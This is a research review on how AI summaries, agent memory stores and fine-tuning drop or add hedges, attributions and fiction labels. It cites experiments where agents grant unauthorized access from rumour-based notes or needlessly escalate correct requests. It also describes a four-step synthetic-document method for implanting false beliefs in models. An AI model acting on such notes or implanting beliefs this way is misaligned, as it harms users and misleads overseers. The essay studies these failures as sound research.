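In most experiments with AI-written reports and summaries, researchers insert false details. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, had 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, the participants saw an AI-generated police report on it. In a conference abstract on the work, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), the researchers conclude that errors in such a report can distort people's memory of the incident and their view of it. Two safeguards gave partial protection, one of which was having people actively review the report.

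The distortion is more striking because these participants had already read the correct version, which readers of a news summary usually haven't. But an invented detail was never presented as someone's claim in the first account, so the experiment can't show what would have happened if the report had turned a neighbour's suspicion into a finding. The experiment could easily be adapted so that the first account says a neighbour suspected something, the report states it as fact, and the memory test asks both what happened and who said so.

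PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes a study that compared misleading summaries and chatbots with honest versions of each. People who read a misleading summary had slightly more false memories than those who read an honest one, but the difference could have been due to chance. The misleading chatbot had the largest effect, and people who talked to it were also the least confident in what they remembered. It may have had a larger effect than the summary because a conversation gives a chatbot several chances to repeat or build on a false detail.

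There is little evidence that telling people a text comes from an AI is an effective precaution. Flam (2025), the columnist who described the robbery study, writes that AI can alter memories even when people know the material is AI-generated. This shows that knowing doesn't fully protect people, but it may still help. Testing that would require a comparison with people who didn't know.

Scepticism doesn't seem to protect readers completely either. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw AI summaries and user reviews. They ranked the summaries below the reviews and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it that way, and it often influenced people who had marked it as unhelpful. *First Impressions* suggests that warnings meant to increase scepticism may not help much, since these people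 were already sceptical and hadn't noticed the influence. Asking them to consider how the summary had affected their decision might work better, much as pressing a key for each error helped the readers of fiction, but the researchers only propose this and have not tested it.

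## Agent memories that store hearsay as fact

An AI agent often can't check a summary against its source, as a person usually can, because it reads only the short notes in its memory about past conversations. The agent's software rewrites each conversation into these notes in a step called memory consolidation. If this step drops a hedge or leaves out who said something, the agent lacks that information every time it uses the note.

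### From a remark to a stored note

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, divide the work of a memory system into extraction, updating, retrieval and answering. The example that opens Kwon's FACTWASH paper shows what can happen to a remark along the way:

1. Conversation: a user mentions that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning".
2. Extraction: a model picks out what seems worth keeping and writes, "Alice was elevated to administrator status on August 3, 2026."
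3. Updating: the software compares the new note with older ones and may merge, replace or delete some of them.
4. Retrieval: in a later session, a request comes in for access under Alice's name. The software searches for notes with a related meaning and finds this one.
5. Answering: the agent reads the note without the conversation and grants access that Alice never had.

At the second step, "someone said" disappeared, which is frame loss. "This morning" became a date. That is useful because "this morning" would soon be meaningless, but it also makes gossip look like an official record. "Promoted" became "elevated to administrator status", although the quoted remark could just as well be about a job title. Kwon says nothing in this case was hallucinated, but the administrator status seems to be an addition.

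Extraction instructions can encourage such changes. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) gives a default prompt that calls for "short standalone statements" a later agent can rely on. A model that follows this prompt closely may leave out "someone said".

Retrieval preserves hedges but doesn't help the agent notice them. Many systems convert each note into a list of numbers and look for notes with similar numbers. "Alice is probably an admin" was about as close to the unhedged claim (0.91, where 1 is identical) as a confident paraphrase was (0.90). A simple classifier could still separate hedged from unhedged notes perfectly using the same numbers, so a hedge survives in a stored note if the extracting model writes it down.

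Some agents also take working notes before writing to long-term memory, so a frame can be lost at either step. Kwon followed ten sessions through both steps in a pilot for *Explicit, Not Longer*. The word-list detector from FACTWASH flagged the first step in nine sessions and the second in one. Yet when Kwon read the ten working notes, nine still contained a hedge or an attribution, and Kwon left open which step does more damage.

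### What memory products kept

*Manufactured Confidence* compares a control that stores every message word for word with two products, mem0 and LangMem, that use a model to rewrite conversations into facts. Kwon gave each system remarks about Alice's promotion to "admin", a level of access she didn't have. Both products turned every remark into an unqualified statement of fact, which the control never did.

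These rates of 100% and 0% are weaker evidence about hedges than they seem. The five wordings in the paper's appendix contain no hedge, although Kwon calls the remarks hedged. One is "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday", a casual but unqualified claim, so a note that states it as fact doesn't make it more certain. The products instead left out who said it. The score counts a note as a failure if it has no attribution, such as "said" or "user:". The control puts "user:" in front of every message, so its rate of 0% follows from its design.

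Omitting the speaker from a memory can still matter, because who made a claim may determine what an agent is allowed to do with it. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) builds a benchmark around this distinction, in which a statement directly from the user can authorize an action, but the same statement from the assistant or a software tool can't.

Two smaller tests used remarks with real hedges. One was on Zep, a product that stores facts as links between people and things and updates them over time. In a test with twelve invented people, Zep never stored "probably an admin" as a definite fact, but it did store 11 of 12 rumours and all 12 claims attributed to somebody as definite facts. It also kept the original messages, so an agent could in principle check the stored facts against them.

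The other test, from the FACTWASH paper, ran an unmodified copy of mem0 on ten pieces of hedged hearsay. Kwon reports that mem0 stored eight notes and nothing for the other two remarks, and that the detector flagged five of the eight (95% interval 31% to 86%). The detector also wrongly flagged one of five notes from well-sourced remarks, so a flag doesn't prove that a frame was lost. The results also vary between runs. In one run, mem0 stored nothing for a remark that produced the clearest error in another.

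In one flagged case, the remark was "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg". The stored note dated her promotion to "around late July or early August 2026", although the rumour contained no date. A second detector checked all 13 notes from the test for added content and flagged eight. Five only replaced a word like "yesterday" with the actual date, and two invented a date. The last changed "reportedly" to "user reports", which makes the user the source of a claim the user had only passed on.

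### Which wordings agents act on

Kwon tested how the wording of a note affects decisions by putting different versions of the same false claim directly into an agent's instructions, without a memory product. The agent controlled access to files at four levels (viewer, editor, admin and owner). The false claim was that Alice was an admin, when she was really a viewer. The table shows the percentage of requests the agent wrongly granted.

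| Wording of the note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Flat, from "a user" | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Flat, from a forged "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "Reportedly" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 68 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Probably" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
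| "Recorded" but "never verified" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mix of requests that Kwon generated determines the 81% figure. An agent that treats Alice as an admin grants everything up to admin level and refuses owner-level requests, so 81% means that it acted on the note whenever it could. The five figures in the first row are identical for this reason and don't count as separate measurements, so the useful comparison is between rows. Kwon ran the models at temperature zero, where a model gives nearly the same answer each time, but the contrast between flat and hedged claims held in a smaller rerun at a higher temperature. Each rate describes 72 constructed decisions and doesn't estimate how often agents make this mistake at work.

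Kwon concludes that agents respond to how confident a note sounds, not to its source. Some of this behaviour is reasonable. An agent can't tell a forged "system of record" from a real one, and in a company whose policy is to go by stored clearances, a note that states a clearance as fact is enough. Kwon acknowledges that the grants count as unauthorized only under the experiment's rules. If the agent is right to trust such a note, the mistake happened earlier, when the memory store recorded the claim as fact.

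Including the word "reportedly" made almost no difference. Claude Sonnet mentioned the problem in its written reasoning for 18 of the 19 grants it made, while GPT-4o mini and Llama didn't mention it in any of their 19. Kwon identified these mentions by searching for keywords. Other hearsay phrases had no consistent effect. In a further test, Claude Sonnet made no wrong grants when a note began with "I heard", while Llama treated the note exactly like a flat claim. Keeping the frame is therefore not always enough for agents, just as it isn't for human readers.

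This weakness may be fading. Across several hearsay phrases, GPT-5.4, the strongest model Kwon tested, wrongly granted only 5% of requests, compared with 37% for Claude Sonnet and 54% for GPT-4o mini. But the smaller GPT-5.4 mini still wrongly granted 41%.

Hedges also worked less well in a second task, in which agents approved expenses against an inflated budget figure. When the figure was stated without a hedge, agents wrongly approved expenses in 38% of cases, and the source again made no difference. When "probably around" preceded the amount, four of the five models still wrongly approved expenses in 30% to 38% of cases. This is understandable because an approximate budget is usually good enough for judging a small expense, whereas "probably an admin" is a poor basis for opening a restricted file.

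When Alice was really an admin but a flat note listed her as a viewer, all three models that Kwon tested refused every request she was entitled to make, so the agents weren't simply inclined to approve requests.

Adding unnecessary doubt to a memory, a form of frame addition, can also stop an agent from doing work that it has enough information to do. When the stored clearance was correct but labeled unverified, Claude Haiku escalated 74% of requests instead of deciding them, Claude Sonnet escalated 42%, and Qwen escalated none. Without the label, every model decided every request correctly.

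### Old remarks and a second source

A note that was true when written can cause the same trouble. Kwon constructed conversations in which a user mentioned Alice's promotion, the talk moved on to other things, and Alice later became a viewer again. When the same conversation mentioned this change, mem0 and LangMem both updated their notes, and the agent made no wrong grants in 16 requests. When the change happened elsewhere, both kept the promotion as a current fact, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0's notes and 12 of 16 with LangMem's.

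No memory system could have recorded a correction it never received, and Kwon didn't run this test on the word-for-word store, which would presumably have kept the old remark too. But a store can control whether a note shows how old its information is. In the paper's examples, mem0 wrote that the promotion happened "around June 19, 2026", which helps a careful reader judge whether the note is out of date. LangMem wrote "last week", which refers to a different week depending on when an agent reads it.

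*STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 scenarios about outdated memories, found that a model may recognize that a memory is out of date and still fail to act on the new information. Questions that assumed the old information was still true also easily misled models.

People can also plant false memories deliberately, and a store that preserves hedges is little defence against somebody who leaves them out.

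A second source did restore correct decisions. Kwon gave three models the false note that listed Alice as an admin and access to a staff directory that listed her as a viewer, and told them to check one against the other. All three decided all 30 requests correctly. When the note was the only information available, telling the models to distrust it made them all escalate every request, even when the note was right.

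The directory was accurate by design, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the second source is out of date too. The sources must also be independent, because two notes that come from the same rumour don't confirm each other. An agent that sees only the notes may be unable to tell that they share a source.

### How often notes lose a frame

The FACTWASH corpus suggests that the answer depends heavily on the kind of conversation. Kwon labelled notes that models wrote from two kinds of source, then sorted the bad notes by type of error.

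| Source of the notes | Bad notes | Lost a hedge, speaker, negation or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations containing hearsay | 20 | 11 (55%) |
| Business email from the company Enron | 29 | 2 (7%) |

The 55% is a share of the bad notes only. Kwon describes it in *Explicit, Not Longer* as a share of the notes drawn from hearsay, but the counts in the FACTWASH paper rule that out. The share of all notes with a lost frame would be lower. The hearsay conversations were also written to contain hearsay, so 55% is an upper bound for that setting and not an estimate for ordinary talk.

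The other 27 of the 29 bad notes from email contained wrong, invented or inferred claims. In one thread, somebody asked Lynn and Steve whether the logistics department could build a report, and this became a claim in the note that Lynn works with Steve in logistics. Kwon counts this as fabrication rather than frame loss, because nobody had claimed that they worked together. The share was lower in the hearsay conversations, where nine of the 20 bad notes had faults of this kind.

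Kwon, an independent researcher, wrote all three papers alone and did all the labelling. In a second pass over 40 of the email notes, Kwon gave the same label 70% of the time (kappa 0.47). The hearsay labels also came from an earlier procedure, different from the one used for the email labels. The gap between 55% and 7% is large enough that the direction is probably right, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

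Independent studies confirm that stored notes are often wrong, though they don't count lost frames separately. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) audited 400 notes from two collections of long conversations and found that 17% to 21% had no adequate support in the earlier conversation, even when they searched beyond the passages cited with each note. These errors include plans recorded as things that had already happened, which is frame loss, but also invented causes and wrong dates.

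Checking a note against a single sentence can wrongly mark it as unsupported. In the same audit, about 60% of the notes that seemed unsupported by their citations had support elsewhere in the conversation. If a user reports a rumour about Alice on Monday and confirms it on Tuesday, a note that states it as fact is correct, but a checker that sees only Monday's message would wrongly report that the note had dropped a hedge. Even with more context, automatic checkers accepted 59% to 89% of the unsupported notes, depending on the model and method.

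Chen and colleagues tested another way that memory systems lose track of who said something. In their artificial conversations, the assistant sometimes mentions a false detail about the user, who neither confirms nor denies it. A good memory system should leave such details out. On the shorter of two sets of conversations, mem0 left out 57% of them and MemOS 45%. A third product, Memobase, left out 81%, but it also stored only 15% of the things it should have remembered, so it probably left out many of the false details just because it stored so little.

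Models can lose track of who said what. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models identified their own output almost perfectly when the task made few demands on memory, but lost this advantage after a delay. An assistant with this problem may treat its own earlier guess as something the user told it.

### Role-play and hypotheticals in real memories

Real ChatGPT memories look better than most of these tests suggest. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories from data that ChatGPT users donated. ChatGPT wrote 96% of them without an explicit request. A model judge rated 77% as directly stated by the user or paraphrased from the user's words, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some memories were rated too low because the judge couldn't see files that users had uploaded.

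The judge's scale measures support, not frames, but a few of the published examples involve frames. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana", which turns a request into a preference. Another user asked ChatGPT to give somebody a more interesting occupation than travel writer. ChatGPT stored that this person's occupation "has been changed to a creative director for a sustainable fashion brand". The person is apparently an invented character, but the memory omits this, so ChatGPT could mistake the character for a friend or client in a later session.

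In other cases, ChatGPT preserved the hypothetical context or attributed a description to the user. A user experimenting with a political model wrote about taking away the senate's power to dissolve the house. The memory records the change as one made "in their model", so it doesn't read as a real constitutional reform. Another memory records that a user "describes their hair as looking like a basket of bananas", which attributes the comparison to the user.

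A system could avoid confusing fiction with fact by not storing fiction. In *ChatGPT Bugs On Saved Memory Feature*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a writer complains that ChatGPT wouldn't remember a character from their story. ChatGPT replied that memory was for facts about the user and not for "fictional or roleplay canon". This is ChatGPT's account of the rules, not a statement by OpenAI. For a novelist, a note such as "In the user's novel, Daria is a doctor" would be true and more useful than no note.

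Mistaken notes can also affect people who never used the system. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, a larger analysis of 12,112 ChatGPT memories, found that 5.8% contained identifying details about real people other than the user, such as relatives and colleagues. A model labelled the memories, and the analysis concerned privacy, not accuracy. Users can open their own list of memories and delete an error, but a colleague in Alice's position wouldn't know the note existed.

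## Training models on documents labelled as fiction

People can open and correct an agent's stored notes, but what a model learned in training exists only in its parameters. An assistant draws on that training whenever somebody asks a question without attaching a document. If the training data included the novel in which the lower town floods, the assistant may mention the flood when asked about the town's history. Its answer will then be right only if the model also learned that the flood comes from a novel.

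Models are much better at treating a document as fiction when the fiction label is in the prompt than when developers have trained them on the labelled document. A model can refer to a label in the prompt while answering, but after training on the document, neither the label nor the document is in the prompt when the question comes.

### A story in the prompt

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B to separate correct from incorrect answers to yes/no questions. They then replayed a role-play in which an AI praises the power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. By the end, the probe classified wrong answers on that topic as correct, while its output on basic science questions hardly changed. A science-fiction story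 clearly framed as fiction had a much weaker effect, so playing a part seems to change what the model treats as true more than reading a story does.

When fiction isn't labelled, models are more likely to keep accepting true statements if the fiction is well known. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested 21 open models on true statements they had previously accepted. Before each question, the prompt listed 100 other statements as though they were true. Some lists came from fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean"), and others used place names invented for the test. The median model stopped accepting 27% of the true statements about cities after the list from fiction, and 51% to 53% after lists with invented names.

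Dies and colleagues also retrained a probe with the same fictional or invented statements labelled as true. In every subject, retraining changed the probe's classification of fewer than 8% of the true statements from true to not true. The models' internal separation of real facts from made-up ones therefore seems more stable than their answers, although retraining a probe is a different intervention from changing a prompt.

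### Writing a false claim into a model

To study what happens when a claim is in the training data, researchers use synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on machine-written documents that all take some claim for granted. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The procedure has four steps:

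1. Describe, in several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true.
2. Have a language model write and revise about 40,000 documents from that world, such as news articles, textbooks and research papers.
3. Mix in the same number of ordinary web pages, so that the model doesn't start mentioning cakes everywhere.
4. Fine-tune a finished assistant to predict the next word of these texts, as in its initial training.

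A model that repeats "450°F" may have learned only the phrase, so Slocum and colleagues tested whether it would apply the claim and maintain it when challenged. They asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They told it that it had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns, and they applied probes trained on general true and false statements to see whether they classified the claim as true or false.

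The trained models passed most of these tests, except on claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model trained on that law used it to solve physics problems but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. When Slocum and colleagues put the false claims in the prompt instead of training on them, the model used them in its work but often dropped them when challenged.

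A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model to find any difference between implanted claims and true ones, still detected most of the false claims, though not the most plausible ones. It relied partly on internal activity associated with hypothetical scenarios. The model may therefore store an implanted claim a little like a hypothetical, even though it answers as if the claim were fact. But the synthetic documents also contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have been detecting that.

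### Forty thousand disclaimers

Slocum and colleagues then labelled the training texts. The shortest label said that the document was synthetic and that somebody had put it into language models' training data "to make them believe something false". A longer one also listed which parts were false. In other trials, the label instructed the model to pretend the claims were true. They removed all labels before testing.

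| Label | Training texts | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|
| Short disclaimer | Documents | Lower for blatantly false claims only |
| Disclaimer listing the false parts | Documents | Lower for blatantly false claims only |
| Short disclaimer | Conversations | Lower for blatantly false claims only |
| Instruction to pretend | Documents | None for blatantly false claims, partly lower for others |
| Instruction to pretend | Conversations | No belief in any type of claim |

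Here "none" means the model did not come to believe the claim. The disclaimers failed even though the model could understand them. When the researchers showed it a labelled document and asked whether the document was trustworthy, it easily found the disclaimer and answered no.

Pretending worked in conversations, which led Slocum and colleagues to suggest that a model can learn to say false things as part of a role without changing its ordinary answers. Another possibility is that the model had less to learn from the conversations because the instruction already summarized the false claims. Slocum and colleagues did not test either explanation directly.

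Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with famous ones, invented ones or none at all also made no clear difference to the models' belief in the claims. A summarizer can preserve "according to" when the source is in its context, but these models learned a claim about equally well whoever it was attributed to.

Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, found a similar failure in the much smaller Qwen3-8B, with strongly worded fiction labels before and after each document. One set of documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Others described an invented dentist, 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented things. After training on the labelled documents, the models treated the content as fictional in only about 9% of answers, averaged over four tests. Models trained without the labels did so in 15%, so the labels brought no visible benefit.

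### The same claim in the prompt and in training

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, compared the two situations inside one model, Qwen3-8B. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates activity in a model's middle layers into the words that activity makes more likely. They applied it just after the model read a claim in its prompt and counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "wrong".

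| Version of the model | Claim in the prompt | Average number of "false" words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on documents asserting one false claim | The same claim | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents asserting one false claim | A different false claim | 0.324 |

The original model registered a false claim as false while reading it. After training on documents that asserted the claim, the model registered it like a true one, though it still registered other false claims as false.

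Sutradhar and Roger also tried to train a model to accept any claim placed in a special part of its prompt. They used documents about thousands of false claims, with each document preceded by its claim. On simple questions about new claims, the original model acted on the claim without naming the prompt as its source in 9% of answers, and after training on 10,000 claims it did so in 86%. The count of "false" words in a similarly trained model fell to 0.013. Further training can therefore remove a model's habit of saying where a claim came from, and faithful summaries depend on that habit.

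The habit of mentioning the prompt was harder to remove in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. It learned to act on about 90% of the claims, but at most 20% of its answers did so without mentioning the prompt. The smaller model's new beliefs were also weaker than those from training on a single claim, and it gave them up more often when a user objected.

### Why the content might outlast the label

Nobody has established why training keeps the content and loses the label, but the training objective suggests a hypothesis. For a text made up of words w₁, w₂ and so on, next-word training tries to reduce

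L = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gave to each word after reading the words before it. Every word adds one term to the sum. In a 500-word document with a 20-word disclaimer, the disclaimer supplies about 4% of the terms. Penman suspects that this small share is part of the problem. A disclaimer that is identical in every document probably teaches the model even less, because the model soon predicts it almost perfectly.

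The training objective also doesn't measure whether the events happened. "The lower town flooded" and "In the novel, the lower town flooded" are equally useful for predicting the novel's next chapter. Training would penalize the model for dropping "In the novel" only if other training texts reported that the real town had stayed dry. This would fit Slocum and colleagues' finding that disclaimers helped only with blatantly false claims, for which the model had already learned a competing answer. Their longer disclaimers did no better than the short one, so the disclaimer's share of the words can't be the whole explanation.

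In Penman's longer runs, models drifted further towards believing the labelled documents as they saw more of them. Longer training should have helped if fine-tuning taught models a document's content first and its status as fiction later. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, found a similar order in a single-layer toy model, which memorized individual facts within a few steps and only much later learned to separate true statements from false ones.

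Models can learn that something is fictional. For example, they can identify Harry Potter as a character in a novel. Ordinary training data contain many reviews, interviews and encyclopedia articles that discuss him as a character, and these may teach models that he is fictional better than a warning attached to the story would. A small informal experiment posted on an online forum seemed to support this idea. Attributing a false story to a known fiction author reduced belief in it more than just stating that it was false. But the experiment used a single claim, and the experimenter later agreed that differences in phrasing explained much of the result.

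### Goggles that edit the training

Penman's remedy leaves the documents unlabelled and changes how the model learns from them. In ordinary training, each batch of text produces a gradient, which is used to adjust the parameters so that the text becomes more likely. Penman's module, Goggles, is a set of small networks that add a correction to the gradient used in each training step, so that the model learns the content along with its status.

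The module first has to learn what correction to make:

1. Qwen3-8B reads a document in its prompt with a statement that the document is fictional, and answers questions about the content. Penman saves these answers as a target.
2. A fresh copy of the model trains on the same document without the statement, while Goggles corrects its gradients.
3. The copy answers the questions with no document in view. A program measures how far its answers are from the target, and how far its answers to unrelated questions have moved from the original model's.
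4. The program adjusts Goggles to reduce the sum of these two differences, then repeats the process with other documents.

The model already handles the fiction label well when it appears in a prompt, and Goggles learns to make training produce the same behaviour. Once Goggles has learned this, it stays fixed and can correct training on new documents. The corrected model then runs without Goggles.

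The table shows the percentage of answers that treated the content as false. The "safety test" version of Goggles teaches the model that the documents are planted material from an AI safety evaluation.

| Training method | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Other invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled documents | 22 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Labelled documents | 22 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Goggles, fiction | 94 | 76 | 89 | 94 |
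| Goggles, safety test | 99 | 90 | 93 | 98 |
| In-context distillation | 95 | 100 | not run | not run |

Penman gives the result as roughly 91%, although the four scores for the fiction version average 88%. The score also counts any coherent answer that treats the claim as false, so a model can pass by denying that Sheeran won without remembering that a fictional document said he did. The safety-test version is better evidence that a model can learn where a claim came from. In the dentist test, 79% of the answers that rejected the claim named the planted source, and the model never named it in answers to neutral questions. In the Sheeran test, which asked a wider mix of questions, only 10% of the answers that rejected the claim named the source.

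In-context distillation, the simpler alternative in the last row, worked at least as well as the fiction version wherever Penman tried it. It trains the model simultaneously on the documents and on answers from a copy given the fiction label. Unlike Goggles, which can be reused, it needs new questions and answers for every subject. Covering the 74 novelists and other invented things would have taken about 1,000 questions, so Penman didn't run it there.

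Preparing Goggles takes a lot of computing, however. One version took about 190 hours of computing time on H100 chips, and each new frame, model or training configuration needs its own version. Goggles also stops working if the later training uses a lower learning rate, meaning smaller steps, than it was prepared with. Penman worked alone and tested one model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, training only a small set of added parameters. The same model graded the answers in the novelist and invented-things tests.

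Goggles doesn't identify fiction, either. Somebody has to decide which documents to pass through it, and it then applies the same frame to all of them. A novel with accurate geography is a hard case because it mixes true facts with invented ones. In Penman's tests, the fiction version disturbed the model's knowledge of true facts around the invented subjects hardly more than ordinary fine-tuning did, but the test documents were built around a planted claim, unlike most novels.

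### When Harry Potter starts to look real

Training on invented documents can also make a model worse at telling whether things the documents never mention are real or fictional. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, call this "reality drift". They trained Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents about AI systems with odd habits, such as promoting themselves. They had the model complete "Is Harry Potter real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of the two answers. Training raised the probability of "real" from 1% to 55%. For the Tyrell Corporation, the android maker in *Blade Runner*, it rose from 3% to 53%.

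The size of the effect depends heavily on the training. After Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on documents about a single false claim, the average probability it assigned to well-known fictional things being real rose only from 0.2% to 6.3%. For invented things that were new to the model, the probability rose from 0.8% to 34.3%. As in the experiments by Dies and colleagues, judgments about familiar fiction changed less than judgments about unfamiliar inventions.

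Nutter and colleagues reduced the drift by training a version of the model from before post-training, then adding the resulting change in parameters to the finished assistant. This lowered the figure for Harry Potter to 25% and for the Tyrell Corporation to 18%. They suspect that training the finished assistant directly damages what it learned in post-training. Starting each document with a marker that the model reads but doesn't learn to produce roughly halved the average probability for both known fiction and invented things. However, it also made the model show the intended habits less often.

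A probe of the model's internal activity, which scored how real things seemed, suggested a different kind of damage. After direct training, scores for real things fell from 76% to 60%, while scores for invented things rose only from 45% to 50%, shrinking the gap from 30.0 to 9.7 percentage points. If the probe is right, training on convincing inventions may do more to make a model treat real things as invented than to make it treat invented things as real. That would be frame addition inside the model itself.

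## Prompts, record formats and training that keep the frame

Before a developer can train or instruct a model to keep a frame, somebody has to decide how the model should treat the hedges, allegations and inventions in other people's texts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, has several relevant rules. The rules below come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates, including one in August 2026 that clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

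### OpenAI's rules for changing a text

When a user asks for a translation, annotations or a new format, the assistant "should not change any aspects of the text" that the user didn't ask it to change. The examples don't include summaries, which have to change the source text. But a user who asks for a shorter text hasn't asked for a more certain one, so the same rule would seem to forbid dropping an "alleges" or an "if".

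OpenAI illustrates the rule with a developer who asks the model to add type labels to a function that probably contains a bug. The model should add the labels without fixing the bug. In a chat, it should also point out the bug below the code. If another program will use the output directly, it should return only the code. A separate warning under the summary of a dangerous leaflet is like the chat case. An agent's stored notes are closer to the case where a program uses the output, which leaves no room for a warning.

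Another rule prohibits both leaving out doubt and exaggerating it. In the example, a user asks why a company called Acme wants to buy another company, though neither has officially confirmed the plan. The approved answer begins "There are reports suggesting that" and mentions the lack of confirmation. OpenAI marks two other answers as violations, one because it states Acme's motive as fact and the other because it calls everything speculation and never tells the user what the reports contain.

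The rules also separate sincere claims from ones that both sides understand as invented. In one example, a user writing a satirical article asks for made-up government statistics, and the approved answer supplies an unemployment rate of 2.3%, "according to the Ministry of Finance". OpenAI comments, "It's not lying if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth". That is fair within the conversation, but anyone who later finds the sentence in a stored note, without the original request, sees an official figure with a named source.

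OpenAI's guidance ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right answer, and puts a confident wrong answer last. This ranking makes sense for questions about the world, but in a summary it would reward stating the inspector's allegation as fact whenever the allegation happened to be correct. A developer who turned the ranking into training data would need a separate rule for reporting what a source claims.

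These are aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully meet them.

### Which instructions help

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Belem and colleagues progressively added instructions to their prompts for rewriting scientific findings, asking models to preserve the meaning, add no unsupported content, and keep the original's level of certainty. With all three instructions, certainty distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news versions, averaged over five models.

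The instructions about meaning and unsupported content reduced upward and downward shifts in certainty by about the same proportion, so findings still became more certain more often than they became less certain. Only the instruction about certainty removed this imbalance. For paraphrases, the share of findings that became more certain fell from 26.7% with the original prompt to 19.4% with all three instructions. The share that became less certain fell less, from 23.9% to 20.7%. Belem and colleagues conclude that prompting rebalances the errors without preventing them. Rebalancing does little to help someone who reads a single summary, because excessive caution in other summaries doesn't correct an exaggeration in that one.

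Together, the three instructions removed nearly all the extra distortion that came with newspaper style. With the original prompts, asking for a news version instead of a paraphrase added 13.7 points of distortion, but with all three instructions it added only 1.8. The distortion that arises whenever a model rewords a finding remained.

The experiment itself may have caused some of the remaining 40%, through the judge's false alarms and the paraphrase prompt's ban on copying phrases from the source.

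A vaguer instruction can backfire. Peters and Chin-Yee compared a simple request for a summary with two other prompts, one telling the model to take a deep breath and work step by step and the other telling it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many of 100 summaries of medical abstracts contained a generalized conclusion. Twenty of the abstracts themselves contained one.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
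|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Overall, the accuracy prompt nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), and the step-by-step prompt had no significant effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only one of the six models that did better when asked for accuracy.

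Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but did not test, that mentioning inaccuracies might cause them, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. The prompt may instead have made the summaries longer or more emphatic about their conclusions. A summary counted as generalized if even one of its statements was, so each extra statement would have made that more likely.

This doesn't contradict the results of Belem and colleagues, who measured certainty, not scope, and used other wordings and mostly other models. An instruction could help preserve certainty and still broaden the scope. But the instruction that removed the upward tilt was the one that explicitly mentioned certainty, so a user who cares about scope should probably ask for it explicitly too, for example by telling the model to state who took part in the study and for how long. Neither study tested this.

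Peters and Chin-Yee propose that developers automatically add an instruction to report results in the past tense. This would improve scores on their test, which counts the present tense as a generalization, but it would help readers less. "The drug improved blood sugar control" is in the past tense and still omits the dose, the 26 weeks and the placebo.

### Lower temperature, with opposite results

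The two studies clash more directly over temperature. If a model gives each possible next word i a score zᵢ, the probability of choosing it at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

A low T concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring words. At zero, the model always takes the top one, which engineers call greedy decoding.

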